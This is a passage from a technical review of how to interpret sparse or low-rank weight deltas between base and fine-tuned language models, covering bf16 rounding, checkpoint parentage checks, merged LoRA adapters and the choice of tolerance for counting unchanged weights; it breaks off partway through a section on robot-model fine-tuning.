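# Baselines and confounds in interpreting sparse or low-rank weight deltas from fine-tuning

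## What a weight delta is and what is inferred from it

A weight delta is the change that fine-tuning makes to a neural network's weights. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a mathematics model. A language model's weights are numbers arranged in matrices, and each matrix has its own delta. If fine-tuning turns a matrix W into W′, the delta is ΔW = W′ − W, subtracted entry by entry. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) counts 168 matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers alone of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion weights.

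Many developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, so anyone can compute the deltas without the training data or code. This makes deltas attractive evidence in the dispute over whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning gives a model something new or mostly brings out what was already there. Researchers have found deltas in which most entries are zero, deltas concentrated in a few directions, and deltas that are very small compared with the original weight matrices. Some have concluded that training made a local, simple or superficial change. The measurements support that conclusion only if they would have come out differently had it been false.

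### Sparsity, rank and size

Update sparsity is the fraction of entries in the delta that count as zero. The definition needs a stated rule for what counts as zero, because a difference of one ten-millionth can be a change under one rule but not under another.

Rank concerns directions instead of positions. For an input vector x, the product ΔW·x is the amount by which fine-tuning alters the matrix's output. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

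$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by σ, and puts the result along the output direction u. The input directions are mutually orthogonal, and so are the output directions. The σ are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

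Two norms measure the size of a delta. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest length that ΔW can give to an input of length one. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Many papers call its square the energy of the delta and refer to the share of that energy in one direction.

Two small matrices show that these properties are independent:

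$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | S | D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zero entries | 67% | 0% |
| Singular values | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Rank | 3 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spectral norm | 0.2 | 0.3 |

As a delta, S would change only three of the nine weights, but it would alter the output for every input except zero. D would change all nine weights but leave the output unchanged for any input whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0). The two have the same Frobenius norm. So a delta can be sparse without being low-rank, and vice versa.

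Real deltas can also be sparse without being low-rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that most weights in the released models they measured had not changed after reinforcement learning. In the four models they checked for rank, the deltas had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. Altaf points out that, strictly speaking, the deltas of real models have full rank. Researchers therefore use looser measures of rank, such as the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the energy, and the choice of measure can change the result a great deal.

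### How training produces a delta

Training methods that recur in this literature include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT trains a model on written examples and raises the probability of the given answer, token by token. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with a fixed copy of the starting model as the reference. In RLVR, the model generates its own answers, an automatic checker such as a unit test or a comparison with the known result scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. All three methods can update every weight of the model, which is called full fine-tuning.

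LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts which changes are possible, and a developer can combine it with any of the other three. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the delta. In the notation of *Beyond Higher Rank* (2025), the model computes with W + (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a scaling factor. The rank of the product cannot exceed r. With r = 1, a column of three ones multiplied by the row (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives the matrix D above, so a LoRA delta can easily be dense even when the developer chooses a low rank.

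The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into changes of the weights, and for language models it is nearly always a variant of Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the algorithm divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. A hat marks the corrected values. One step of AdamW, the version in general use, is then

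$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t$$

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step.

The fraction in the middle matters most for interpreting deltas. If a weight's gradient stays constant at g, the numerator equals g and the denominator equals |g|, so the fraction is +1 or −1 and the weight moves by η. A constant gradient a thousand times smaller gives the same step. If the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, its values partly cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the weight moves by less than η. Kingma and Ba therefore described the steps as approximately bounded by the learning rate.

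That bound is a good rule of thumb, but a burst of large gradients after a long quiet spell can push the fraction above 1, because the average m responds within about ten steps while v, at the default β₂ of 0.999, takes hundreds. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) constructed such a case with 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by constant large ones, and the fraction peaked at 6.57 after twelve of the large gradients. They proved a ceiling of about 7.27 for β₂ = 0.999 and 1.16 for 0.95, the value that several large developers use. They did not measure the fraction during a real run, but they argue that it stays near 1 because about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, which leaves no quiet spells.

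The decay term is usually much smaller than the gradient term. The common form above, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives with a typical λ of 0.1, multiplies the decay by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a weight of 0.01, the gradient part of a step is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the decay part 3 × 10⁻⁹. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated decay from the gradient because the older method adds a penalty to the loss, and Adam's division then weakens the decay for weights with large gradients. The algorithm in that paper does not multiply the decay by the learning rate, so the same λ can mean very different amounts of decay in the two forms. Anyone comparing two training recipes has to find out which form the software uses.

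The learning rate and the number of steps roughly limit the size of every entry in the delta. Four hundred steps at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the setting Miahi and Belilovsky used for RLVR, can move a weight by about 0.0012 if every step goes in the same direction. The median weight magnitude in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they trained, is about 0.0099.

Saving the model adds one more transformation. A checkpoint is a file of weights saved during training, and most released checkpoints store each weight in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. The gap between neighboring bf16 numbers is wider for larger weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper about models that control robots, puts the gap next to a weight w at between |w|/256 and |w|/128. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, about twenty times the 0.000003 step in the example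 above.

For this reason most training software keeps fp32 master weights, a 32-bit copy in which small steps add up, and rounds them to bf16 for the model's computations. The bf16 value changes only when the accumulated movement crosses the midpoint between two neighbouring bf16 values. A weight near 0.01 that starts at the centre of its rounding interval needs about ten steps in one direction to cross it. Subtracting two released files gives the difference between two rounded matrices. A zero in that difference means both files hold the same bf16 number, but training may still have moved the weight at every step.

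### Four inferences from deltas

When most entries of a delta are zero, a natural inference is that training was confined to one part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork, and suggested that this may be why it preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does. Their suggestion goes from a count of weights that are identical in two checkpoint files to an explanation of the model's behaviour.

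Low rank has a different interpretation. Altaf writes that "a low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change", whereas full rank suggests a diffuse one. *HyperAdapt* (2025), which presents a fine-tuning method with very few trainable parameters, takes the rank of the delta as the number of orthogonal directions that fine-tuning uses, and measures it by counting singular values above 0.01. With a fixed cutoff like this, the measured rank depends on the size of the delta. Doubling a delta with singular values 0.02 and 0.006 raises its count from one to two, although no direction has been added.

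*Behemoth* (2026) studies how to remove knowledge from models trained on synthetic data. After full fine-tuning on a single edited fact, fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions captured 95% of the delta, which the paper takes as a sign that fine-tuning "naturally finds a low-rank adaptation". But when the researchers trained fewer blocks of the network, the rank of the deltas fell, in some cases by a factor of ten. Because rank depended so heavily on this training setting, it is a less reliable measure of how simple the edit was.

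Researchers use small weight deltas as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which proposes that alignment training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. If the hypothesis is true, one might expect alignment to change the weights only slightly. Researchers then infer the reverse, that a small change in the weights means a superficial change in behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did when they found that post-training barely altered a rank measure of the full weight matrices. This inference needs separate support, because a deep change in behaviour might require an equally small change in the weights.

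The last inference comes from comparing several runs. If the same positions change under different random seeds and different data, the pretrained model may contain a structure that training changes each time. Mukherjee and colleagues interpreted the overlap between their runs as evidence of such a structure, which they called partially transferable. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that RLVR runs from one starting model changed many of the same positions, but attributed this to a bias in how optimization moves through the weights of a given pretrained model. It called the sparsity a "superficial artifact" of that bias. Overlap alone does not show whether the positions form a subnetwork with its own function or are places where changes are easy to make or easy to record.

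### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is false. For an observation E and a hypothesis H, the strength of the support is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

and multiplying the prior odds of H by this ratio gives the new odds. A LoRA delta is the plainest example of a worthless observation. Its rank is at most r whether the training data taught one phrase or a whole language, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

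Most cases are less extreme. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of 100 runs that train only a subnetwork yield a mostly zero delta, and that 90 of 100 runs that train every weight also yield one because rounding hides the small changes. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and someone who began with even odds ends at a probability of 51%. A mostly zero delta is therefore almost no evidence that only a subnetwork was trained, even though it fits that hypothesis very well. It isn't evidence for the opposite view either, because a small delta that any training run would have produced doesn't show whether the change was superficial or deep.

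Altaf applies this standard to instruction tuning. A delta with a few dominant directions is informative about instruction data only if fine-tuning on other data gives a different result. The denominator of the ratio is the difficult part in practice, because "not H" includes everything else that could have produced the same numbers. For weight deltas, there are five rival explanations to rule out.

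The simplest confound is a wrong pair of checkpoints. If the fine-tuned model did not start from the published base model, the subtraction either includes changes from another stage of training or compares two models with no common origin, and nothing computed from the result can be trusted. Rounding can undermine the subnetwork inference most directly, but it can also create overlap between runs. Small weights have finer bf16 gaps, so the same small weights are the most likely to show a change in every run, even if the runs have nothing else in common. Training settings such as the learning rate, number of steps, optimizer, weight decay and choice of layers to train can also make a delta small or sparse, whatever the data contain.

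Two rival explanations remain. The first is that fine-tuning on any text may produce the observed pattern, in which case the pattern is not evidence of alignment or reasoning in particular. A control fine-tune tests this by training the same model with the same settings on data that lack the content under study. The second is that a random matrix may score about the same on the chosen measure, in which case the score reflects the matrix's shape more than the effects of training. Computing the score for a random matrix takes minutes. Control runs need more compute, but not much more for small models. Altaf's fine-tunes on instructions, Wikipedia text and code, with models of about 0.4 and 0.5 billion weights, each took between one and four hours on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

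## Checking that the two checkpoints can be compared

Subtraction works on any two checkpoints whose matrices have matching shapes, even if neither model was fine-tuned from the other. Measures computed from the difference often look reasonable even then, so a few checks are needed before interpreting it.

The easiest check is to confirm that the two files differ. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how a model's internal representations develop during training, used public checkpoints of the Pythia models. In a widely mirrored copy of Pythia-2.8B, the files for the standard version were byte-for-byte copies of those for another version. A community report also describes identical files for different training steps between 0 and 6,300. Subtracting one such file from its duplicate gives all zeros, which looks like perfect sparsity. Because the files load normally and have the right size,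 the paper recommends computing a content hash, a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, for every checkpoint. Checkpoints from different training steps should have different hashes.

### Parentage

The test for descent is the cosine between the two sets of weights:

$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij} W'_{ij}}{\lVert W \rVert_F \, \lVert W' \rVert_F}$$

The cosine similarity between the weights of two networks is near 0 if they started from different random initializations. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. If the delta is orthogonal to the original weights and has ρ times their Frobenius norm, the cosine is 1/√(1 + ρ²), which is 0.995 for a delta one tenth the size of the weights. Altaf measured 0.99 or more for seven released pairs of base and instruct models.

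The same check exposed a problem with OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes two stages of base model training, a long pretraining on mostly web text and a much shorter mid-training on higher-quality data. Ai2 ran the mid-training three times for the 1B model. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, only the third run went into the final model, and users can fine-tune from the final checkpoint, which is the repository's main revision. The README of Ai2's *OLMo* code repository also identifies the main revision as the end of the third run. Anyone who wanted the SFT model's delta would naturally subtract the main revision's weights from the SFT model's weights.

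Altaf found a cosine of 0.00 between those two checkpoints across all 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. They do not share an initialisation. The true parent appears to be a checkpoint that Ai2 published on a separate branch, `stage2-ingredient3-step23852-tokens51B`, whose cosine with the SFT model is 0.995. It is the end of the third mid-training run, which the README lists as the content of the main revision. Altaf did not confirm the cause of the mismatch with Ai2, so it remains unknown.

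The wrong delta had almost the same stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate, as the true delta: 0.077 of the maximum, against 0.080. A random matrix had 0.336. Trained weight matrices are themselves concentrated in a few directions, and so is the difference between two of them. Size would have distinguished the two deltas better. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by a matrix 1.41 times as large as either, whereas the true delta was 9.8% of the size of the weights. *ZipLLM* (2025), which uses the similarity between models to compress their files, found the same contrast in individual entries. Three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B differed from their base by small values clustered around zero, while the differences between models with different pretraining were spread much more widely, even when their architectures were almost identical.

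A high cosine shows that two models are related, but not which is the parent. The final checkpoints of Ai2's two exploratory runs had a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, 0.004 below the true parent's. At equal norms, that gap makes the delta about a third larger, and the excess comes from differences between mid-training runs. With light fine-tuning, the gap nearly disappears. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of model merging, reports a fine-tune that ended 6.34 from the released weights it started from, which had a norm of 1,427, and 6.67 from another fine-tune of the same weights. Both distances correspond to a cosine of about 0.99999.

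*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) resolves such cases with a third checkpoint from the same family. Deltas measured from the true parent to two of its fine-tunes point in almost unrelated directions. Deltas measured from one fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune point in similar directions, because both reverse the first fine-tune's training. The average cosine between the two deltas was 0.023 when measured from a parent and 0.553 when measured from a child. In a collection of 176 language-model checkpoints, picking the checkpoint with the lower cosine identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions. Telling a parent-child pair from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The ground truth was the lineage that developers declare on Hugging Face, and Li and colleagues warn that such records can be incomplete or inconsistent.

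The cosine can also be low when a model was fine-tuned from the base it is compared with. Altaf measured 0.20 to 0.60 between Qwen's specialist models for code and mathematics and their bases. Qwen's developers had trained the specialist models on so much extra data that the deltas were about as large as the weights. Some ways of rescaling or permuting a model's weights also lower the cosine without changing the function the model computes. For example, doubling an attention layer's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves their product, and therefore the attention scores, unchanged. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, tested copies of Llama-2-7b altered in these ways, and the cosine with the original fell to 0.60 after rescaling and 0.39 after permutation. Their method compares the singular values of products such as that of the query and key matrices. On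 a scale from 0 to 1, it gave both copies 0.98, and gave two unrelated models 0.00 and 0.50.

### Zeros that the training method imposes

Even with the right parent, part of a delta may be zero because training could not change those weights. Altaf froze the embeddings, the matrix that turns each token into a vector, and left them out of every measurement. Counting them would have raised the sparsity of every run by the same amount, whatever the data. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) presents a more extreme case. Its fine-tuning method trains the whole output layer but updates only a small share of the other weights, picked at random before training. At its 0.5% setting, more than 99% of the delta is zero by design.

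Unchanged entries in the embeddings should be counted separately, even when the embeddings are trainable. The embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and a row used only for input receives a gradient only if its token occurs in the training data. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, 81% of embedding entries were bit-identical after fine-tuning, compared with 2% in the model's head and 6 to 7% in the three layers listed. If embeddings made up 30% of such a model's parameters, the pooled sparsity would be about 29%, which doesn't match any of the measured parts.

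Unchanged rows also limit the delta's rank, since a matrix with k nonzero rows has a rank of at most k. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* measured the deltas of Google's Gemma-2B-it and found that the embedding delta had rank 97 out of a possible 2,048. Every other matrix's delta was within 46 of its maximum rank. Absent tokens can't explain this on their own, because Gemma also uses the embedding matrix to compute its output probabilities, so every prediction sends some gradient to every row. Counting the nonzero rows would show whether about a hundred tokens account for the whole embedding delta.

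In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. An expert that receives no tokens during fine-tuning gets no gradient, so its delta is zero except for any weight decay. An expert can also receive many tokens and still show no change. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights. The adapter covered the shared experts, which process every token. When they merged the adapter into a release that stores those experts in 4 bits, none of the stored expert weights changed. Logging how many tokens each expert receives would distinguish the two cases.

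### Merged LoRA adapters

A developer who trains with LoRA can add (α/r)BA to the frozen weights and publish only the sum, which looks like any other checkpoint. Before the sum is rounded, its delta from the frozen weights has rank at most r. Merging several adapters normally means adding their deltas, as *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) describes, so the merged delta has rank at most the sum of their ranks.

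Some merging methods remove this limit. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) merged eight vision models that each had adapters of rank 16. Simple addition gave deltas with the expected rank of 128. TIES, which trims entries from each delta before combining them, gave an average rank of 766 out of 768. A high-rank delta in a released model therefore doesn't rule out LoRA, and low rank may only mean that the developer used it.

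Rounding can hide a LoRA delta too. If the developer merges the adapter and stores the result in bf16, the delta between the two files is

$$\Delta W_{\text{stored}} = \mathrm{bf16}\!\left(W + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\right) - W = \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA + E$$

where E is the rounding error, at most half the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers in each entry. These errors are small, but they are spread over the whole matrix and have no low-rank pattern. Adding them usually brings the strict rank up to the maximum or close to it.

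In an invented example, the weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix all have a magnitude near 0.01, and a rank-16 adapter has 1% of the matrix's norm. If that norm is spread evenly over the adapter's 16 directions, each has a singular value of about 0.10. The rounding errors act like random noise of up to 0.00003 per entry, with a largest singular value of about 0.0023. Counting the singular values above 1% of the largest gives roughly 1,800 directions instead of 16. But the top 16 directions hold 97% of the energy, and the next singular value is more than 40 times smaller.

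Looking for a sharp drop in the sorted singular values is therefore a better test for a merged adapter than counting the nonzero ones. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) estimates adapter ranks from such drops without needing the base model. Subtracting two LoRA models with the same base cancels the base and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks, r₁ + r₂.

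If the adapter is very small, there may be no drop left to find. In the bf16 release that Sandha and colleagues made, the median entry of the trained update was 1.5% of a bf16 gap, and merging changed only 2.6% of the entries in the adapted matrices. The stored delta kept 34% of the update's norm, and its cosine with the update was about 0.26, so only about 7% of its energy (the squared cosine) lies along the update that training produced. Merging and rounding made the delta 97% zeros and probably high-rank, so someone who had only the two files might conclude that full fine-tuning had changed a sparse subnetwork.

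Sandha and colleagues trained this adapter with the rounding included when computing the loss. An ordinary LoRA run on the same data kept the same share of its norm, but lost most of its benchmark gain after merging. *Sol-H3* (2026), a paper on faster inference for a video model, found that merging an adapter into bf16 weights gave a 35% relative error in the video prediction, compared with running the adapter separately. The error was 6% when the merged weights were kept in fp32. If the developer has published the adapter itself, computing the delta directly from A and B is better.

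### Differences between the files

Some differences between checkpoint files come from how the developer stored or assembled the model. Only some of them are reversible.

| Difference | Effect on the delta | Can it be undone before subtracting? |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 base, bf16 fine-tune | Almost every entry is nonzero, even where training changed nothing | Yes, by rounding the base to bf16 |
| 8-bit or 4-bit storage | Small changes vanish, and those that survive become larger jumps | No. Use a 16-bit release if there is one |
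| Resized vocabulary | Shapes differ, or the same row stands for different tokens | Yes, by matching rows token by token and leaving out new ones |
| Fused matrices | Rank limits add up: rank-16 adapters on query, key and value can give rank 48 | Yes, by splitting the matrix |
| Rescaled or permuted matrices | The delta is large although the model computes the same function | Only if the scale factors or the new order can be recovered |
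| Averaged checkpoints | The delta combines several training runs | No, unless the developer also published the separate runs |

You can often tell the storage format from the file size, because bf16 takes two bytes per weight and fp32 takes four. The repository page for Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* lists 5.95 GB for the main revision, far more than a 1B model needs in bf16. The mid-training checkpoint that Altaf identified as the true parent is also in fp32.

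Ai2 made the final 7B base model by averaging three mid-training runs. That average is the parent of any model fine-tuned from it, so subtracting one of the three runs instead would repeat the sibling error. If the fine-tuned release is itself an average of several runs, a weight that only one of them changed can still show up as changed, and the delta looks less sparse than that of any single run.

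### Checklist

1. Hash both files. If the hashes match, at least one label is wrong.
2. Compare formats, shapes and vocabularies, and undo whatever the table above lists as reversible.
3. Compute the cosine for each matrix against every plausible parent, including branches and intermediate checkpoints. If two candidates are nearly tied, use a third checkpoint from the same family.
4. Find out which parts were frozen and which experts received no tokens, and leave them out of the sparsity count. Report embeddings separately.
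5. Look for a published adapter, or for a sharp drop in the singular values.

The analysis should stop if the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' weights is near zero and no rescaling or permutation explains it, because the difference between the files is then not a weight delta, even if its rank looks plausible.

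## Separating unchanged weights from updates lost to rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar preference methods, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights the same in ten released models. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were still the same after more than 8,000 training steps. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights "effectively inert".

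They also examined 21 checkpoints from one training run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps of a solution. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% formed the final subnetwork. On average, about 7% of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints, and Mukherjee and colleagues described these as the weights that had received a non-zero gradient update. But they compared stored weights, not gradients, and all their models were in bf16, so rounding could have hidden many of the updates.

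### The smallest change that bf16 can store

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven bits give 128 equally spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight w with 2ᵉ ≤ |w| < 2ᵉ⁺¹, the spacing and the distance to the nearest rounding boundary are therefore

$$\text{spacing} = 2^{e-7}, \qquad \text{half spacing} = 2^{e-8}$$

Between 2⁻⁶ (0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (0.0313), bf16 numbers are 2⁻¹³ apart, or about 0.000122. A weight of 0.02 is stored as the nearest one, 0.02002, and any value within about 0.000061 of that rounds to it. A training step of 10⁻⁶ therefore leaves the stored weight unchanged.

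With fp32 master weights, the stored value changes after about 61 such steps in the same direction. If each step goes up or down at random, reaching a rounding boundary takes about 61² steps on average, or roughly 3,700. Without master weights, the software adds 10⁻⁶ to 0.02002 and rounds the result back to 0.02002 at every step, so steps of this size never change the weight, even if they all go in the same direction.

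The wider spacing around larger weights may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that normalisation-layer weights hardly changed. Those weights are multipliers, often around 1. Between 1 and 2 the bf16 spacing is 0.0078, so a step of 10⁻⁶ would have to repeat about 3,900 times in one direction before the stored value changed.

It is possible to calculate how much sparsity rounding would produce if there were no subnetwork at all. Suppose that every gradient is pure noise and every weight takes random steps of about the learning rate η. After T steps, its total movement is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation η√T. With fp32 master weights, the chance that the stored value is the same at the end as at the start is

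$$P(\text{unchanged}) \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2^{e-8}}{\eta\sqrt{T}}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a run of 400 steps, the formula gives:

| Weight magnitude | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 69% | 24% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 96% | 46% |

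Miahi and Belilovsky measured median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177 across five models. With weights of this size, a run in which every weight moved equally could look 87% sparse at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 12% sparse at 10⁻⁵. These values fall within the ranges reported for reinforcement learning and SFT, which often use different learning rates. The calculation is crude because real gradients are not pure noise. Weights that keep moving in one direction would change more often than the table suggests, and smaller steps would leave more weights unchanged.

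### Choosing the rule for zero

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two bf16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's default tolerance for checking gradients. For weights above about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 numbers are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so this rule is equivalent to checking whether the two values are identical. Below 0.002, where weights change most easily, the spacing is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and the rule counts some weights as unchanged although their stored values differ.

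An appendix to their paper gives the update sparsity at several tolerances. Five of its twelve models show how much the choice can matter:

| Model | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl (PPO) | 52.5% | 53.2% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | 59.4% | 60.3% | 89.1% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | 71.8% | 73.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 76.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl (GRPO) | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

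A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is almost the same as an exact comparison, because only weights smaller than about 0.000002 in magnitude have representable values spaced more closely than that. Nearly half the weights of the math-shepherd model count as changed at this tolerance, compared with fewer than a fifth at 10⁻⁵. For deepseek-math-7b-rl, the tolerance makes almost no difference, so very few of its weights had nonzero changes smaller than 10⁻⁵. Across all twelve models, the share of weights counted as unchanged is 53–96% at 10⁻⁵ and 50–88% at 10⁻⁸. The model with the lowest share at both tolerances, mistral-orpo-alpha, is missing from the main results, which give 68.5% as the minimum.

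Zhu and colleagues used a relative rule instead. They counted a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Two different bf16 numbers of the same sign differ by at least 1/256 (about 0.004) of the larger one, so only identical numbers pass this test. Zhu and colleagues argued that a fixed tolerance can overestimate or underestimate the share of unchanged weights. When both files are in bf16, a fixed tolerance can only overestimate it, because identical numbers pass under any tolerance.

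Under the relative rule, 36.3% to 91.7% of weights were unchanged in twelve RLVR models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models. The rule alone does not explain the lower values for RLVR, since these were mostly newer models with different training. But the gap between RLVR and SFT remains under an exact comparison, so the 10⁻⁵ tolerance does not cause it.

### Experiments that vary precision or step size

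Measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky are strong evidence against inferring zero gradients from unchanged weights. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and no weight decay, and repeated the runs with four random seeds. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value.

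They argue that the updates are sparse because Adam's steps are usually too small to change a weight stored in bf16. At that learning rate, a single step of typical size can change only weights with magnitudes below roughly 0.0008, and 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger. The observed sparsity was even higher because many gradients changed sign from step to step, so their updates partly cancelled out.

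The 99% sparsity is for one step, so it isn't comparable with the 68.5% to 96.0% for whole training runs. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart, sparsity was still above 97%. According to their appendix, the main runs used pure bf16 training, in which lost updates cannot accumulate. In a separate run with fp32 master weights, sparsity per step stayed above 99.4%, so the single-step result does not depend on discarding small updates.

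A more direct test of rounding is to compare the weight changes from the same training step in two number formats. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, did this for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, recording its weights before and after each update. On average, each update in their GRPO run changed 99.46% of the fp32 master weights but only 0.61% of the bf16 weights. In four other reinforcement learning setups, more than 99.4% of the weights changed in fp32 and 0.60% to 0.70% in bf16.

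Hu and colleagues then compared other formats, keeping the learning rate, data and algorithm the same. In fp16, which has ten fraction bits to bf16's seven, 2.43% of the weights changed. In the coarser fp8 format, only 0.07% did. These differences come from the format, so a subnetwork defined as "the weights that changed" would be about four times as large in fp16 as in bf16.

Altaf found the same dependence over whole fine-tuning runs without reinforcement learning. He first stored the weights in bf16 during training, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. He discarded these runs. For the experiments he reported, he stored the weights in fp32 but still computed in bf16, and at most about one weight in 100,000 remained unchanged. Sparsity in the discarded runs was as high as Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, so high sparsity is not specific to reinforcement learning.

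*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the corresponding experiment for reinforcement learning. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, training entirely in fp32 eliminated the sparsity there. Zhu and colleagues say that the sparsity mostly vanished and that task performance did not improve. If both accounts are right, the model's performance depended on neither the sparsity nor the additional weight changes that fp32 preserved.

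Whether an update is lost to rounding depends on the size of the step as well as the number format. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained with different learning rates, higher rates left fewer weights unchanged. Training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so they could not explore very high rates. In their main runs, sparsity fell from nearly 100% to about 98% over the first 20 steps, while the learning rate rose from zero to its full value. Sparsity then recovered to between 99% and 99.5%, although the learning rate stayed constant. They attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages, which had temporarily made the steps larger while the learning rate was rising.

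Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate so that updates previously lost to rounding would exceed the bf16 spacing, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This supports the rounding explanation, but a higher learning rate can also lead training to different weights. Rounding one set of fp32 weights to different formats is a more direct test because it changes only which updates are visible.

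### Updates lost during training

Without fp32 master weights, a zero in the delta can mean that rounding erased every update to that weight. Training without them is common in software for fine-tuning robot models. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* examined 12 open codebases and found nine with a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 and kept no fp32 copy. Five of the nine trained LoRA adapters, and two of those five also trained the layers that output the robot's actions. All five used learning rates high enough for full-sized steps to survive rounding.

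The study also measured what such storage does to a model's performance. It fine-tuned two robot models, SmolVLA and π0.5, on a set of simulated object-handling tasks. Every comparison used the same learning rate for both kinds of storage:

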